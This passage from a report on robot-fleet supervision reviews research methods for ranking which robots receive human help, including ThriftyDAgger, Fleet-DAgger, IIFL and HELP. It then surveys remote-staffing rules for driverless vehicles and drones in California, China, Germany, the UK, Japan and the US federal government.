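The index rule of Dahiya and colleagues works only if the planner knows how likely each robot is to fail at every point on its route. Nobody has those probabilities for a robot that learned its behaviour from examples, so several research groups have had software learn to rank the robots too. In their experiments, each robot runs a policy, a program that turns what the robot senses into its next action. The policy first learns by copying demonstrations (imitation learning), then from what people do when they take over. Good ranking could therefore both get a robot out of trouble and teach the whole fleet to avoid the same trouble later.

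### Four signals that a robot needs help

One signal that a robot may need help is disagreement among copies of its policy. Researchers train perhaps five copies on different random samples of the same demonstrations, then run them all on the same scene. If the copies steer at 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 degrees, the variance is 0.4. If they steer at -20, -5, 10, 15 and 30 degrees, the variance is 294, which usually means that the scene is unlike most of their training data.

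A program could also measure how far the current scene is from the nearest one in the training data. This is easy when a few numbers, such as position and angle, describe the robot's situation, but much harder with camera images, because two pictures of the same street can differ in every pixel. The experiments therefore mostly use disagreement as a stand-in for distance.

A robot can also need help in a familiar place, such as a narrow gap that it has often failed to pass. To catch such cases, researchers train a second network, called a critic, to estimate from past runs how likely the robot is to reach its goal. The critics in these experiments discount later success, so the estimate also falls with distance from the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot certain to succeed in 50 steps has a risk score of 0.39, and one certain to succeed in five steps has a score of 0.05.

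The last signal is a breached constraint, meaning the robot has fallen over, dropped its load or got stuck. It needs no prediction, but it arrives only after the failure.

### Thresholds and rankings

With a fixed threshold, a robot requests help whenever its score for predicted need exceeds a set value, regardless of the other robots' scores. With a ranking, the available supervisors go to the robots with the highest scores. Suppose two people supervise 100 robots and the threshold is 0.5. On a quiet morning the highest score is 0.2, so the threshold correctly leaves both people free, while ranking alone would send them to two robots that probably don't need help. In a storm, 30 robots score above 0.5, and the threshold produces 30 requests in no particular order, while ranking sends the two supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. Most of the ranking methods below therefore also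 use a threshold, so that a robot with a low score gets no help even if someone is free.

Ranking different kinds of robots together requires scores that are comparable across them, whereas a threshold can be set separately for each kind. In *IIFL*, Datta, Hoque and colleagues (2023) set a separate threshold for each simulated task, at the level that only 1% of scores exceeded in a trial run. The threshold was 0.12 for a robot balancing a ball and 2.28 for a four-legged walking robot. In a shared queue, a ball-balancing robot in serious difficulty could rank below a walking robot in an ordinary situation.

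One remedy is to subtract the task's average from each robot's score and divide by the task's standard deviation. But if robots fail 1% of the time at one task and 20% at another, an average robot from each would then score zero, although the second needs help far more. Multiplying the probability of failure by its severity would make scores comparable across tasks, provided that the probabilities are accurate. A critic can separate risky moments from safe ones within a single task without being that accurate.

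### Scaled Autonomy: learning which robot a person would choose

A person who can keep track of four robots may be lost with twelve. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, used people's choices among four robots to make the choice for them among twelve:

1. A person drives one robot, and the robots' policy learns to copy the recorded actions.
2. The person watches four robots and drives whichever one they like, while the system records each choice.
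3. A neural network learns to give each robot's situation a score φ that explains those choices.
4. With twelve robots, the system puts the person in control of the robot with the highest score and chooses again every 15 time steps.
5. The policy trains again on what the person did in step 4.

The model assumes that the person chooses robot i with probability

P(i) = e^φ(i) / (e^φ(1) + e^φ(2) + … + e^φ(n))

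If four robots score 2, 1, 0 and 0, the person picks them with probabilities of 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. The formula treats each choice as a comparison between the robots. Someone who drives robot A may also have wanted to help robot B, so a robot that isn't chosen may still need help.

Swamy and colleagues compared this model with a simpler one that treated every unchosen robot as not needing help. In simulations where a program stood in for the person, this model picked the robot that the program's true preferences favored, out of twelve, 79% of the time, compared with 32% for the simpler one. Picking at random would match about 8% of the time.

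Twelve participants then guided twelve simulated robots through a video game with hazards. The teams earned significantly more reward when the system chose which robot the participant guided. Participants also felt more successful, but this difference was no longer significant after they saw their scores. In a pilot test, when the display only highlighted the suggested robot, people tended to get confused and preferred automatic switching. In a much smaller hardware test, one of the researchers drove up to three small wheeled robots around buckets, and the system again improved the result.

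The learned scores can at best reproduce the person's own priorities, including mistaken ones. The method also keeps the person driving all the time, even when every robot is doing well, so it can't show whether a fleet needs less help as it improves.

### ThriftyDAgger: thresholds that fit a budget

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, start from how much help is available. The name refers to DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, an older method that adds people's corrections to the training data. The user sets a budget α, the share of time steps in which a robot may request help, and the program derives the thresholds:

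1. Five or so copies of the policy give a novelty score (their disagreement), and a critic gives a risk score.
2. The program collects both scores for all the situations the robot has visited. With α at 1%, each threshold is the value that 1% of the scores exceed.
3. The robot requests help if either score is above its threshold.
4. The person hands control back when their actions nearly match what the policy would have done and the risk is below its median, a much stricter limit than the one for requesting help.
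5. After each attempt, the policy trains on the person's actions.

The strict limit for handing control back to the robot prevents it from asking for help again moments later. In the simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, the robot asked for help because of novelty in 1.15% of steps and because of risk in 0.79%. Each rate is close to the 1% budget, but together they are nearly twice as high, so a company that staffed for 1% would have too few people.

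The experiments mainly compared ThriftyDAgger with three other methods. In HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and decides when to step in. In SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, the robot requests help when it predicts that its action would differ from a person's, and LazyDAgger also keeps the person in control for longer. After training, the robot succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts with ThriftyDAgger, 57 with HG-DAgger, 48 with LazyDAgger and 24 with SafeDAgger. It also succeeded in 24 when trained to copy demonstrations without any interventions.

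ThriftyDAgger got there with fewer but much longer interventions. Its paper measures the burden on the supervisor as

burden = interventions × (delay per switch + actions per intervention)

In successful training attempts, ThriftyDAgger averaged 0.88 interventions and 43.6 human actions, while HG-DAgger averaged 1.49 and 20.3. If switching took no time, ThriftyDAgger would need about twice as much human work. By this formula, it needs less only if each switch takes more than about 38 time steps. The formula understates HG-DAgger's workload because it leaves out the time the supervisor spends watching.

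A study with ten people included some of that burden. Each person supervised three simulated robots for 350 steps per method and played a card-matching game whenever no robot requested help. With HG-DAgger, they had to watch the robots constantly and could not play.

| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found | Idle steps per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – | – |
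| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 26 |

With ThriftyDAgger, robots completed 80% more tasks than with the next best method, and people found 58% more pairs in the memory game they played while supervising. But three robots still kept a person busy for 179 of 350 steps (51%). At that rate, a fourth robot would keep the person busy nearly 70% of the time, the level above which Cummings and Mitchell reported worse performance. The experiment shows a better way to divide a person's time among a few robots, but not how to supervise dozens.

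A physical surgical robot had to route a cable around four pegs using only camera images. Working alone, it succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts after training with ThriftyDAgger, 10 after HG-DAgger and none after training only on demonstrations. With a person available, it succeeded in all 15 attempts with either ThriftyDAgger or HG-DAgger.

Hoque and colleagues suggest that the budget could be lower at night, when fewer people are available. This would keep the queue short, but the robots would need help just as often, so more of them would have to continue in situations that would have triggered a request during the day.

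### Fleet-DAgger: ranking a hundred robots

*Fleet-DAgger* covers many robots and several supervisors. Hoque and colleagues assume that all the robots do the same job with the same policy, which makes their scores comparable. At every time step, the program does the following:

1. It scores every robot and sorts the robots by score.
2. Supervisors who have not finished a reset, or have not yet spent a minimum time driving a robot, stay where they are.
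3. Other supervisors stay if their robot still ranks high enough, and otherwise go to the highest-ranked robots without help.
4. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if a supervisor is free.

The rule leaves open how to calculate the score, which Hoque and colleagues call the priority function. They compared five:

| Priority function | Which robots get help, in order |
|---|---|
| Constraint | Only robots that have stopped after a failure |
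| Random | Robots picked at random |
| Fleet-EnsembleDAgger | Robots whose policy copies disagree, then stopped robots |
| Fleet-ThriftyDAgger | Robots with a high combined score for disagreement and risk of missing the goal, then stopped robots |
| C.U.R. (constraint, uncertainty, risk) | Stopped robots, then uncertain robots, then robots likely to fail soon |

C.U.R., the researchers' own proposal, ignores stopped robots for the first 250 to 2,500 of the 10,000 steps, depending on the task. Resetting a robot whose policy is still poor only lets it fail again, while driving another robot produces useful training data. That may be sensible in a laboratory, but a taxi company couldn't leave broken cars in the road while its staff taught the others.

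They measured success by return on human effort, the performance of the fleet divided by the human effort spent to obtain it. With N robots and M supervisors, the formula is

return = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + total time spent helping)

Suppose 100 robots and ten supervisors complete 5,000 tasks, and the supervisors spend 40,000 steps helping, which counts as 400 because the experiments measure time in hundreds of steps. The return is 0.1 × 5,000 / 401, or 1.25. If 20 supervisors shared the same work, the return would double to 2.49, although the robots would complete no more tasks and the company would be paying ten extra people. The measure is useful for comparing priority functions with the same staff, but a company can't use it to decide how many people to employ.

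In simulation, 100 robots shared ten supervisors in three tasks: a humanoid walking, a four-legged robot walking, and a robot hand turning a cube. In all three, C.U.R. completed more tasks than the other methods, and its return was up to 8.8 times higher. The supervisors were programs that had already learned the tasks, and each result averages three runs.

Hoque and colleagues also varied the number of supervisors from one to 50. In the two walking tasks, 25 and 50 supervisors performed about the same, and ten gave the highest return. A single supervisor spent almost all the time resetting fallen robots, because they fell faster than one person could reset them. Requiring interventions to last at least five steps worked better than a minimum of one step, which let supervisors give up control too early. It also worked better than a minimum of 20 or more, which kept supervisors from helping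 other robots.

The hardware test used four robot arms pushing small cubes to a target, with two of the researchers as supervisors. C.U.R. was ahead again, but only slightly. Hoque and colleagues say its lead was small because the risk of failure is harder to learn from images, and because people choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, which makes the policy look uncertain when it doesn't need help.

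### IIFL: supervisors who act differently

If one supervisor always steers left around an obstacle and another always steers right, some copies of the policy may go left and others right. Their disagreement produces a request for help, even though either choice is fine. A policy that averages the two would drive straight into the obstacle.

Datta and colleagues replaced the usual policy with one that scores every possible action, with a low score, called energy, for a good action. Such a policy can rate left and right equally well. To decide whether a robot needs help, their method compares the energies E₁ and E₂ that two copies assign:

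difference = average of (E₂ − E₁) over copy 1's actions + average of (E₁ − E₂) over copy 2's actions

If both copies assign an energy of 0 to left and to right, the difference is 0, even if one copy goes left and the other right. If copy 1 assigns 0 to left and 5 to right, and copy 2 does the opposite, the difference is 9.9 and the robot ranks high. The method otherwise follows the Fleet-DAgger rule, ranking uncertain robots first, then stopped robots.

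Datta and colleagues tested the method with 100 simulated robots and ten programs acting as supervisors. In the test with mixed supervision, the robots had to stack one cube on another, and the programs fell into four groups that gripped the cube by different faces.

| Method | Average reward | Cubes stacked |
|---|---|---|
| IIFL | 784 | 26.7 |
| Usual policy, help by disagreement | 230 | 7.0 |
| IIFL's policy, help at random | 166 | 0 |

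The last row is the clearest evidence in these experiments that ranking matters, because that method differs from IIFL only in which robots get help. However, the robots' policy was frozen during this test, so it gives no evidence about learning. For every method, the reported return on human effort is almost exactly the average reward divided by 100, which is what the formula gives if all ten supervisors were busy at every step, so the whole gain came from using the same amount of help better.

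In a test on physical robots, two of the researchers supervised four arms pushing cubes around an obstacle, one researcher guiding them clockwise and the other anticlockwise. Over three trials of 150 steps, IIFL averaged 36.3 successes, compared with 7.0 for the usual type of policy with human help, and its return on human effort was about 5.5 times as high. Most of the gap came from the type of policy rather than the help. IIFL's type of policy reached 20.3 successes without anyone driving the robots, nearly three times as many as the usual type with help.

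The method took about one second to compute scores for 100 robots, 340 times longer than the usual method. That delay is short compared with the time a remote assistant needs to understand a scene, but it is too long to help a robot that is about to drop something.

### HELP: two people and twelve robots

The most recent of these systems gives its human supervisors separate roles instead of refining the ranking. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where two people supervise twelve robots. The Teleoperator sits at a virtual-reality station and controls any robot that needs help, a skill that often takes weeks or months to learn. The Floor Operator walks among the robots, resets their workspaces and uses a small keyboard to call for a takeover.

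A model also gives a yes-or-no prediction of whether a robot needs a takeover. Its training data label moments when the Floor Operator called for a takeover as needing help, and moments of normal running as not needing it. If a robot was in trouble while the Floor Operator was busy elsewhere, that moment could be labeled as not needing help, a mistake that Swamy and colleagues avoided. The description of the system includes no ranking for when several robots need help at once.

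Between rounds of work, the policy trains on the Teleoperator's rescues and on the robots' own attempts. Another model first cuts those attempts into segments, keeping those in which the robot made progress or recovered and removing those in which it stood idle or caused a failure.

Zhai and colleagues tested the system on four laboratory tasks, such as putting a beaker in a refrigerator. The comparison version started each round from the same policy and used the same number of rescues, but it did not use the robots' own attempts.

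| Task | Success before training | After the last round, rescues only | After the last round, HELP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Microplate | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Test tubes | 35% | 70% | 95% |
| Stirrer | 55% | 70% | 90% |

Across the seven comparisons, HELP raised the success rate on average 2.2 times as much as the rescues-only version did. All the rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 trials each, so some differences may amount to two or three trials.

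Both versions used the same two people and twelve robots, so the experiment does not test whether that staffing is efficient. The throughput figures don't show this either. HELP reports 42 successful refrigerator tasks an hour, which equals 3,600 seconds divided by the average execution time and multiplied by the success rate, so it leaves no time for resets. If all twelve robots did this task without waiting, the Floor Operator would have to reset about 640 workspaces an hour. At 30 seconds per reset (an invented figure), one person could do 120 an hour, so each robot would make ten attempts an hour and complete eight.

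### Older results that newer work has overtaken

Zhai and colleagues place HELP among several recent systems that learn from interventions. By their account, π*0.6, a 2025 model from the company Physical Intelligence, learns from demonstrations, its own attempts and rescues by remote operators. Two systems from 2026, SOP and *Learning While Deploying*, stream the experience of whole fleets, including interventions, to a central learner.

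HELP starts from π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model already trained on a large amount of robot data. The policies in the experiments from 2019 to 2023 learned one task from scratch, often from a few dozen demonstrations, so their success rates no longer indicate what a company could achieve. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger did worse than ThriftyDAgger. ThriftyDAgger's scoring method did worse than C.U.R. on the only Fleet-DAgger task that included both.

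Disagreement among copies is probably the most outdated of the signals. IIFL showed that it is misleading when supervisors act differently from one another. Newer policies such as π0.5 can also produce several good actions for the same scene, and running five copies of such a large model on every robot would take a lot of computing power. The question of which robot to help first is still relevant, but HELP's experiments did not test it.

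### Does help now reduce help later?

The best evidence comes from a further test of the Fleet-DAgger policies. After training, 100 robots worked for another 10,000 steps, and supervisors could intervene only to reset robots that had failed. The demonstrations-only policy had received extra demonstrations that took about as much human time as C.U.R.'s interventions.

| Human help during training | Humanoid: successes / resets | Four-legged: successes / resets | Hand: successes / resets |
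|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0 / 11,925 | 33 / 1,134 | 70 / 523 |
| Random robots | 746 / 340 | 207 / 232 | 7,360 / 2,954 |
| Fleet-EnsembleDAgger | 618 / 570 | 257 / 109 | 3,032 / 1,765 |
| C.U.R. | 771 / 289 | 257 / 64 | 6,033 / 2,344 |

The claim holds up well for the humanoid. Each reset took five steps, so resets would have kept an average of six people busy after training on demonstrations alone, and 0.14 of a person after C.U.R. training. The four-legged robot also needed far fewer resets. Resets for the hand more than quadrupled, because a robot that can turn the cube makes many more attempts and drops it more often in total. Its resets per success fell from 7.5 to 0.4, but a company would still need more staff than before.

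The results for the random method weaken the case for ranking robots. It used about as much human help as C.U.R., produced a nearly equal humanoid policy, and did better than every ranked method on the hand. C.U.R. was clearly better than random help only for the four-legged robot. Human help while the robots worked taught them much more than extra demonstrations did, but which robots got the help often mattered less.

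ThriftyDAgger gives mixed evidence on whether robots request less help as they improve. Its thresholds work against a decline, because about 1% of scores will exceed a threshold that the program keeps resetting to the top 1%, however good the robot becomes. In the ring task, interventions per successful attempt rose from an average of 0.88 during training to 1.35 afterwards, although the person's total actions halved. In the cable task, interventions fell from 1.42 to 0.40 and actions from 15.2 to 1.5.

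The other experiments add little support. In *Scaled Autonomy*, choosing robots for the participants improved the later policy slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.59). IIFL's physical robots needed 37 resets per trial, compared with 35 for the same kind of policy without interventions. HELP's robots failed much less often after training, which should mean fewer rescues, but someone also has to reset the workspace after a success. The number of rescues Zhai and colleagues collected does not measure how often the robots requested help.

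The robots in these experiments all started with poor policies, which almost any correction could improve. A mature fleet's remaining requests for help may come mostly from rare situations, where each correction improves the policy less. None of the experiments ran long enough to measure that stage.

### Failures that the scores miss

If all the copies of a robot's policy learned the same mistake, they agree on it, and the robot ranks last for help even though it is wrong. The ThriftyDAgger experiments come closest to testing this, because Hoque and colleagues removed the novelty and risk scores one at a time. With a person available, the robot succeeded in all 20 attempts with both scores, in 18 without the risk score and in 12 without the novelty score. Each score evidently caught failures that the other missed. Even 20 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of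 up to 14%.

Critics can also miss failures because their training data contains so few. The risk critic for C.U.R. on the robot hand started with data from nearly 20,000 steps, in which the hand dropped the cube 47 times. Datta and colleagues found that their uncertainty score correlated at 0.69 with the gap between the robot's action and an expert's when they used two copies of the policy, and at 0.80 when they used five. The score is useful for ranking, but many robots with a large gap would still have a modest score.

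Failures that have already happened are easy to detect in these experiments because the simulator reports when a humanoid falls, but a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance may not detect that anything is wrong. According to *HECTOR* (2026), a paper on supervising robot fleets, no universal metric reliably predicts whether a robot's plan will remain sound once the robot starts to carry it out. This claim is a judgement rather than a measured result, though nothing in these experiments contradicts it.

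HELP has a partial safeguard in the Floor Operator, who sees robots that no model has flagged. Random help may also reach robots with low scores, which could be one reason it trained the hand so well. A company could check its ranking by having supervisors look at randomly chosen robots with low scores. If they looked at 1,000 and found five in trouble, the company could estimate that its ranking was missing about one in 200 low-scoring robots.

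### Measured and assumed human effort

| Method | Supervisors | Effort measured | Effort assumed or left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled Autonomy | 12 participants | None | Person drives constantly |
| ThriftyDAgger | 10 participants | Interventions, actions, score in a second task | Delay per switch |
| Fleet-DAgger | 10 programs; 2 researchers | Time spent helping | No delay per switch; fixed reset time; waiting time is free |
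| IIFL | 10 programs; 2 researchers | Time spent helping | Same as Fleet-DAgger |
| HELP | 2 operators | Number of rescues | Hours worked, time spent on resets |

The largest fleets, with 100 robots, were supervised by programs instead of people. These programs knew the state of every robot they joined and could switch to another instantly. Hoque and colleagues list both as limitations of Fleet-DAgger. If a person needed five steps to understand each new scene, a five-step intervention would take ten steps, and ten supervisors could give only half as much help. Longer interventions would then probably work better than the five-step minimum that worked best in simulation.

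## Government rules on remote staffing

Regulators let companies decide which vehicle gets help first, and most also let them decide how many people are on duty. The rules that affect remote staff set a staffing ratio, a maximum response time, staff qualifications or a duty to report. Some are binding, while others are guidelines, requests or laws that have not yet taken effect.

| Rule | Kind | Place | Status in December 2026 |
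|---|---|---|---|
| At least one remote safety officer for every three driverless taxis | Ratio | China | Trial guideline since 2023 |
| One drone per pilot | Ratio | United States | Binding, with waivers |
| 30 seconds to answer a call from emergency officials | Response time | California | In force since 1 July 2026 |
| Two minutes to pass on an order to avoid an area | Response time | California | In force since 1 July 2026 |
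| Driving licence, training and certification for remote assistants | Qualifications | California | Adopted April 2026 |
| Technical qualification for supervisors | Qualifications | Germany | Binding since 2022 |
| Reports of immobilised vehicles to the state | Reporting | California | Adopted April 2026 |
| Number, length and location of stoppages shared with cities | Reporting | California | Requested by San Francisco |
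| Operator's licence for driverless services | Qualifications | United Kingdom | Act passed in 2024; full scheme planned for 2027 |

### California's vehicle department

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits for testing and operating driverless vehicles. It adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* contains the requirements for remote staff, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) extends them to commercial fleets.

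The state's rules set no staffing ratio, but a company must describe how it assigns requests and calculates how many remote assistants it needs at a given time. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its vehicles are safe enough. The safety case must cover response times and the average and maximum latency between vehicle and assistant. Senator Markey had asked Waymo for its worst-case latency and received only medians, but the state can now require that figure.

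The public may never see these figures, because California exempts trade secrets from disclosure. They may also become outdated. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department dropped a plan to make companies submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change. A company now submits one when it applies for a permit or when the department asks, so a fleet could grow a good deal before the department sees new response times.

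The rules set stricter requirements for remote drivers than for remote assistants. A remote driver needs a state permit, a licence held for three years, no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured anyone. A remote assistant needs only a valid driver's licence and training, plus certification for each kind of request. The department had proposed permits for assistants too. It dropped the proposal after companies objected that assistants do not drive, and it accepted that permits would be a burden in a job with high turnover.

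California does not restrict where a remote assistant works or which country issued their licence, so Waymo's agents in the Philippines appear to qualify. The few Motional assistants without licences would not qualify to help cars in the state, even though they never drive them. Remote drivers also have to join a state programme that sends driving records to employers, which probably makes it difficult to hire them abroad.

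Companies have to describe how they prevent fatigue in remote drivers, but the section on assistants has no such requirement. An assistant's mistake can be just as serious, as the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin showed.

### Thirty seconds to pick up the phone

California's strictest staffing requirement concerns communication with emergency officials. Since 1 July 2026, makers of driverless cars have had to run a free telephone line for these officials whenever a car is on a public road. Staff who can see the vehicle's situation must answer within 30 seconds. An official beside the car must be able to reach them just as quickly through its speaker and microphone. These duties follow a 2024 state law, AB 1777.

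A few dedicated staff could probably have prevented the long holds on Waymo's hotline during the December blackout. Even if the dispatchers' two hours and 36 minutes of calls had all been conversation, they would have kept an average of 0.52 people busy over the five hours. By the Erlang C formula, if three people had done nothing but answer the hotline, fewer than one call in 50 would have had to wait. The number of staff needed would be higher if calls came in bursts or if police officers in the street were also calling, but it would still be far below the 70 agents Waymo has on duty. A company therefore needs few people to meet the 30-second rule, provided that they don't also handle requests from vehicles.

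The person who answers the call must be able to immobilise the car, move it as directed or let an official move it, but the rule sets no deadline for getting it off the road. If the company has to send a roadside crew, an ambulance may have to wait even if the call was answered quickly and handled correctly.

The other time limit applies when officials order vehicles to leave or avoid an area. The company then has two minutes to pass the order on to its fleet. When a fire broke out near Grant Avenue during the blackout, the city sent its first such message at 5:32 pm. Under the new rule, Waymo would have had until 5:34 to pass it on to its cars. Relaying an order takes no more staff for a thousand cars than for ten, but it does little about a car already stuck inside the area.

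The department also abolished reports of disengagements, which Goodall and Daw and colleagues used to estimate remote staffing, because it found that they offered no meaningful safety insight. According to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, companies now report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles driven. None of these categories counts requests for remote help. A car that waits 20 minutes for a remote worker's answer and then drives off may not count as immobilised, since the department's definition refers to manual intervention.

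However, the department can limit a company's fleet size, operating area or speed when public safety requires it. That lets it address understaffing without setting a staff-to-vehicle ratio. Waymo said it was reviewing the final rules, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*.

### San Francisco's requests after the blackout

The California Public Utilities Commission opened a proceeding on driverless services in August 2025, four months before the blackout. In its February 2026 comments in the proceeding, SFMTA asked that each company's emergency plan match the size of its fleet and change as the company adds cars or districts. It also wanted companies to consult city agencies about the plans and to test the plans in joint exercises, on the road if necessary.

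The agency's requests would require a company to show that it can handle a disaster, whether by hiring people, changing the software or taking cars off the road. The agency did not ask for a staffing ratio or a response time. This approach allows solutions such as Waymo's blackout message, which no staffing rule would have produced. But an exercise tests only the emergencies its planners anticipated, and they might not have anticipated a surge of confirmation requests.

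San Francisco also asked the commission to reject Waymo's claim that the length and location of its stoppages are confidential. The city wants to use that information to find patterns, such as a depot too close to a fire station. It fears a repeat of its experience with ride-hailing companies, which have contested the release of their data for more than a decade. Waymo saw no issue for the proceeding to address and had argued that only an expert review could show which stoppages mattered. In response, the city proposed reviewing the stoppages with Waymo.

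The city says it has found that companies cooperate most while a permit decision is pending. If that is right, a company's voluntary promise to work with emergency planners is less reliable once it has its permit, and the commission would have to make cooperation a condition of keeping the permit.

### Federal action in the United States

The federal government sets safety standards for vehicles, while states license drivers. Remote assistants fit neither category well, since they are not part of the vehicle and, by most definitions, do not drive it. No federal rule sets how many remote assistants a company must have, how fast they must answer or where they may work.

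After his investigation, Senator Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to act on remote operators, but the agency is not required to do so. Congress was considering bills on automated vehicles in mid-2026, but *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington, described the path to a comprehensive federal framework as uncertain.

The agency warned in July that driverless vehicles were repeatedly interfering with police and other first responders. Later that month it announced that it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles, according to an opinion piece in Streetsblog USA. The piece argues that these standards should cover remote help, with defined powers for each helper, a log of their actions and a quick way to withdraw their authority. A log would not shorten the queue for remote help,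 but it would have helped investigators in Austin, where only a federal inquiry revealed that an agent had answered "No".

The federal government is handling trucks separately. Carrier Atlas' *DOT Tells FMCSA to Rewrite Rules for Autonomous Trucks* (2026) reports that on 8 September the transport department directed its trucking agency to overhaul the agency's operating rules for autonomous vehicles. States are still studying the question too. Transportation Research Board's *Regulatory Assessment for Remote Assistance and Remote Driving* (2026) describes a project for Ohio's transport department that should finish in February 2027.

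### China's one-to-three guideline

The best-known staffing ratio for robotaxis comes from the Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), which allow a taxi service to use remote safety officers at a ratio of "no less than 1:3" officers to vehicles. This means at least one officer for every three vehicles, and MLex's *Highly automated taxis should have safety person on board, Chinese regulator says* (2023) gives the same interpretation.

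The ratio applies to fewer vehicles than most accounts suggest. The guidelines allow remote officers only for "fully autonomous" taxis, in designated areas and with the city's approval. "Highly autonomous" taxis need a safety officer on board. These terms come from a Chinese standard whose levels largely match SAE International's. "Highly autonomous" corresponds to Level 4, and "fully autonomous" to Level 5, a vehicle that can drive anywhere. Read literally, the guidelines would require a person in every Level 4 robotaxi and apply the ratio only to Level 5 vehicles, which nobody operates.

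Chinese companies report many more vehicles per operator. Human Progress, quoting the newsletter AV Market Strategist, reports that Pony.ai reached one operator for 20 vehicles by early 2025 and aimed for 30 by the end of that year. WeRide reports one for 40. According to the newsletter, this is because the 1:3 requirement "has since loosened", but it cites no official text. The guidelines let local transport departments adopt measures that exceed the national standards, which would normally mean stricter rules. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had found no final version of the guidelines online when it published its translation, dated October 2025.

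More likely, the companies operate under other rules. The guidelines cover vehicles that the industry ministry has approved as products, whereas cities run trials under separate national rules from 2021. Cities have also passed their own laws. Caixin's *China Clears More Obstacles for Robotaxis* (2025) reports that Wuhan's would take effect in March 2025 and Beijing's in April. A city could then let one person supervise 40 cars without any change to the 1:3 figure. It would be wrong to call 1:3 the legal limit on Chinese robotaxis today, but there is no good evidence that the ministry repealed it.

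The guidelines set the ratio for remote safety officers, who must be able to take control of a vehicle and deal with an emergency. That is closer to a driver's job than to answering occasional questions. Three vehicles per officer is plausible for that job, given how quickly performance fell in the studies of people supervising several machines. Forty is plausible only if the job has changed to remote assistance, and WeRide has used both terms for the people in its ratio.

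China's GB 44721-2026 standard takes effect on 1 July 2027. TechNode reports that it covers remote assistance and is the country's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. Manufacturers will have to show that their systems are as safe as human drivers, according to The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles*.

### Germany, the United Kingdom and Japan

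Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has provided for a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate a driverless vehicle and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly, and the Act sets no ratio of supervisors to vehicles. The supervisor must immediately deactivate automated driving when the vehicle signals the need, and must immediately contact the passengers if the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition.

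"Immediately" limits response time but doesn't give a number. In German law, *unverzüglich* generally means without culpable delay, so a supervisor who is busy with another vehicle may not be at fault. The company might still be at fault if it put too few people on duty. A court would have to decide how many were enough, and could do so only after something had gone wrong.

An ordinance of 2022 also requires German supervisors to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree or a technician's certificate, whereas California requires only a driving licence. The qualification may improve their judgement about a faulty vehicle, but it seems unlikely to help them recognise a stopped school bus. It would also make each supervisor more expensive and make it harder to find extra ones for a surge.

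Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a driverless service with nobody in charge on board will need a licensed operator, a company responsible for detecting problems during the journey and responding to them. The Act sets no ratio of staff to vehicles and no time limit for responding, leaving the details to regulations. The government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027. The Act also makes it an offence to withhold or falsify safety information, which could matter if regulators later ask for response times.

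Japan first treated the remote worker like a driver and later defined a separate job. The transport ministry (MLIT) asked operators of driverless services in limited areas to match the safety and convenience of a service with a driver on board, in its guideline *限定地域での無人自動運転移動サービスにおいて旅客自動車運送事業者が安全性・利便性を確保するためのガイドライン*. Since April 2023, the Road Traffic Act has allowed Level 4 services with a permit from the local public safety commission. The operator must appoint a supervisor, who can be in the vehicle or at a remote monitoring station. As in Germany, the Act does not set how many vehicles one supervisor may serve.

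### One pilot, one drone

The clearest legal staffing ratio is in aviation. The US rules for small commercial drones, known as Part 107, limit each pilot to one aircraft at a time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive the limit if an applicant shows that the flight will be safe. Companies that stage drone light shows use these waivers to fly hundreds of aircraft with one pilot.

The ratio of one drone per pilot makes sense as a starting point because Part 107 assumes a pilot who keeps the drone in sight and avoids other aircraft. Each extra drone takes attention away from the first, even when nothing goes wrong. Waivers for light shows make sense because the drones follow a programmed routine above an area closed to the public, and the pilot supervises the whole show and can stop it with one decision.

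A waiver system lets a regulator consider how much work the machines create, but only one application at a time. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a fleet limit instead for some flights beyond the pilot's sight. Package-delivery companies with the simpler of two kinds of approval could have up to 100 active aircraft. Unlike a staffing ratio, this limits how many machines could fail together.

### A ratio or a time limit

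An inspector can check a ratio of vehicles to assistants by counting both, without access to the company's logs, and the company knows in advance how many people it has to hire. But the same ratio can be far too generous for one fleet and far too strict for another. Suppose a law allowed 20 vehicles in service per assistant, and two companies each had 200 cars and ten assistants, who take 30 seconds to handle a request. If each car at the first company sends a request every four hours, its assistants are busy about 4% of the time. If each car at the second sends eight an hour, close to the rate that the press reported for Cruise, there is enough work for more than 13 people, and the queue grows all day although the company obeys the law.

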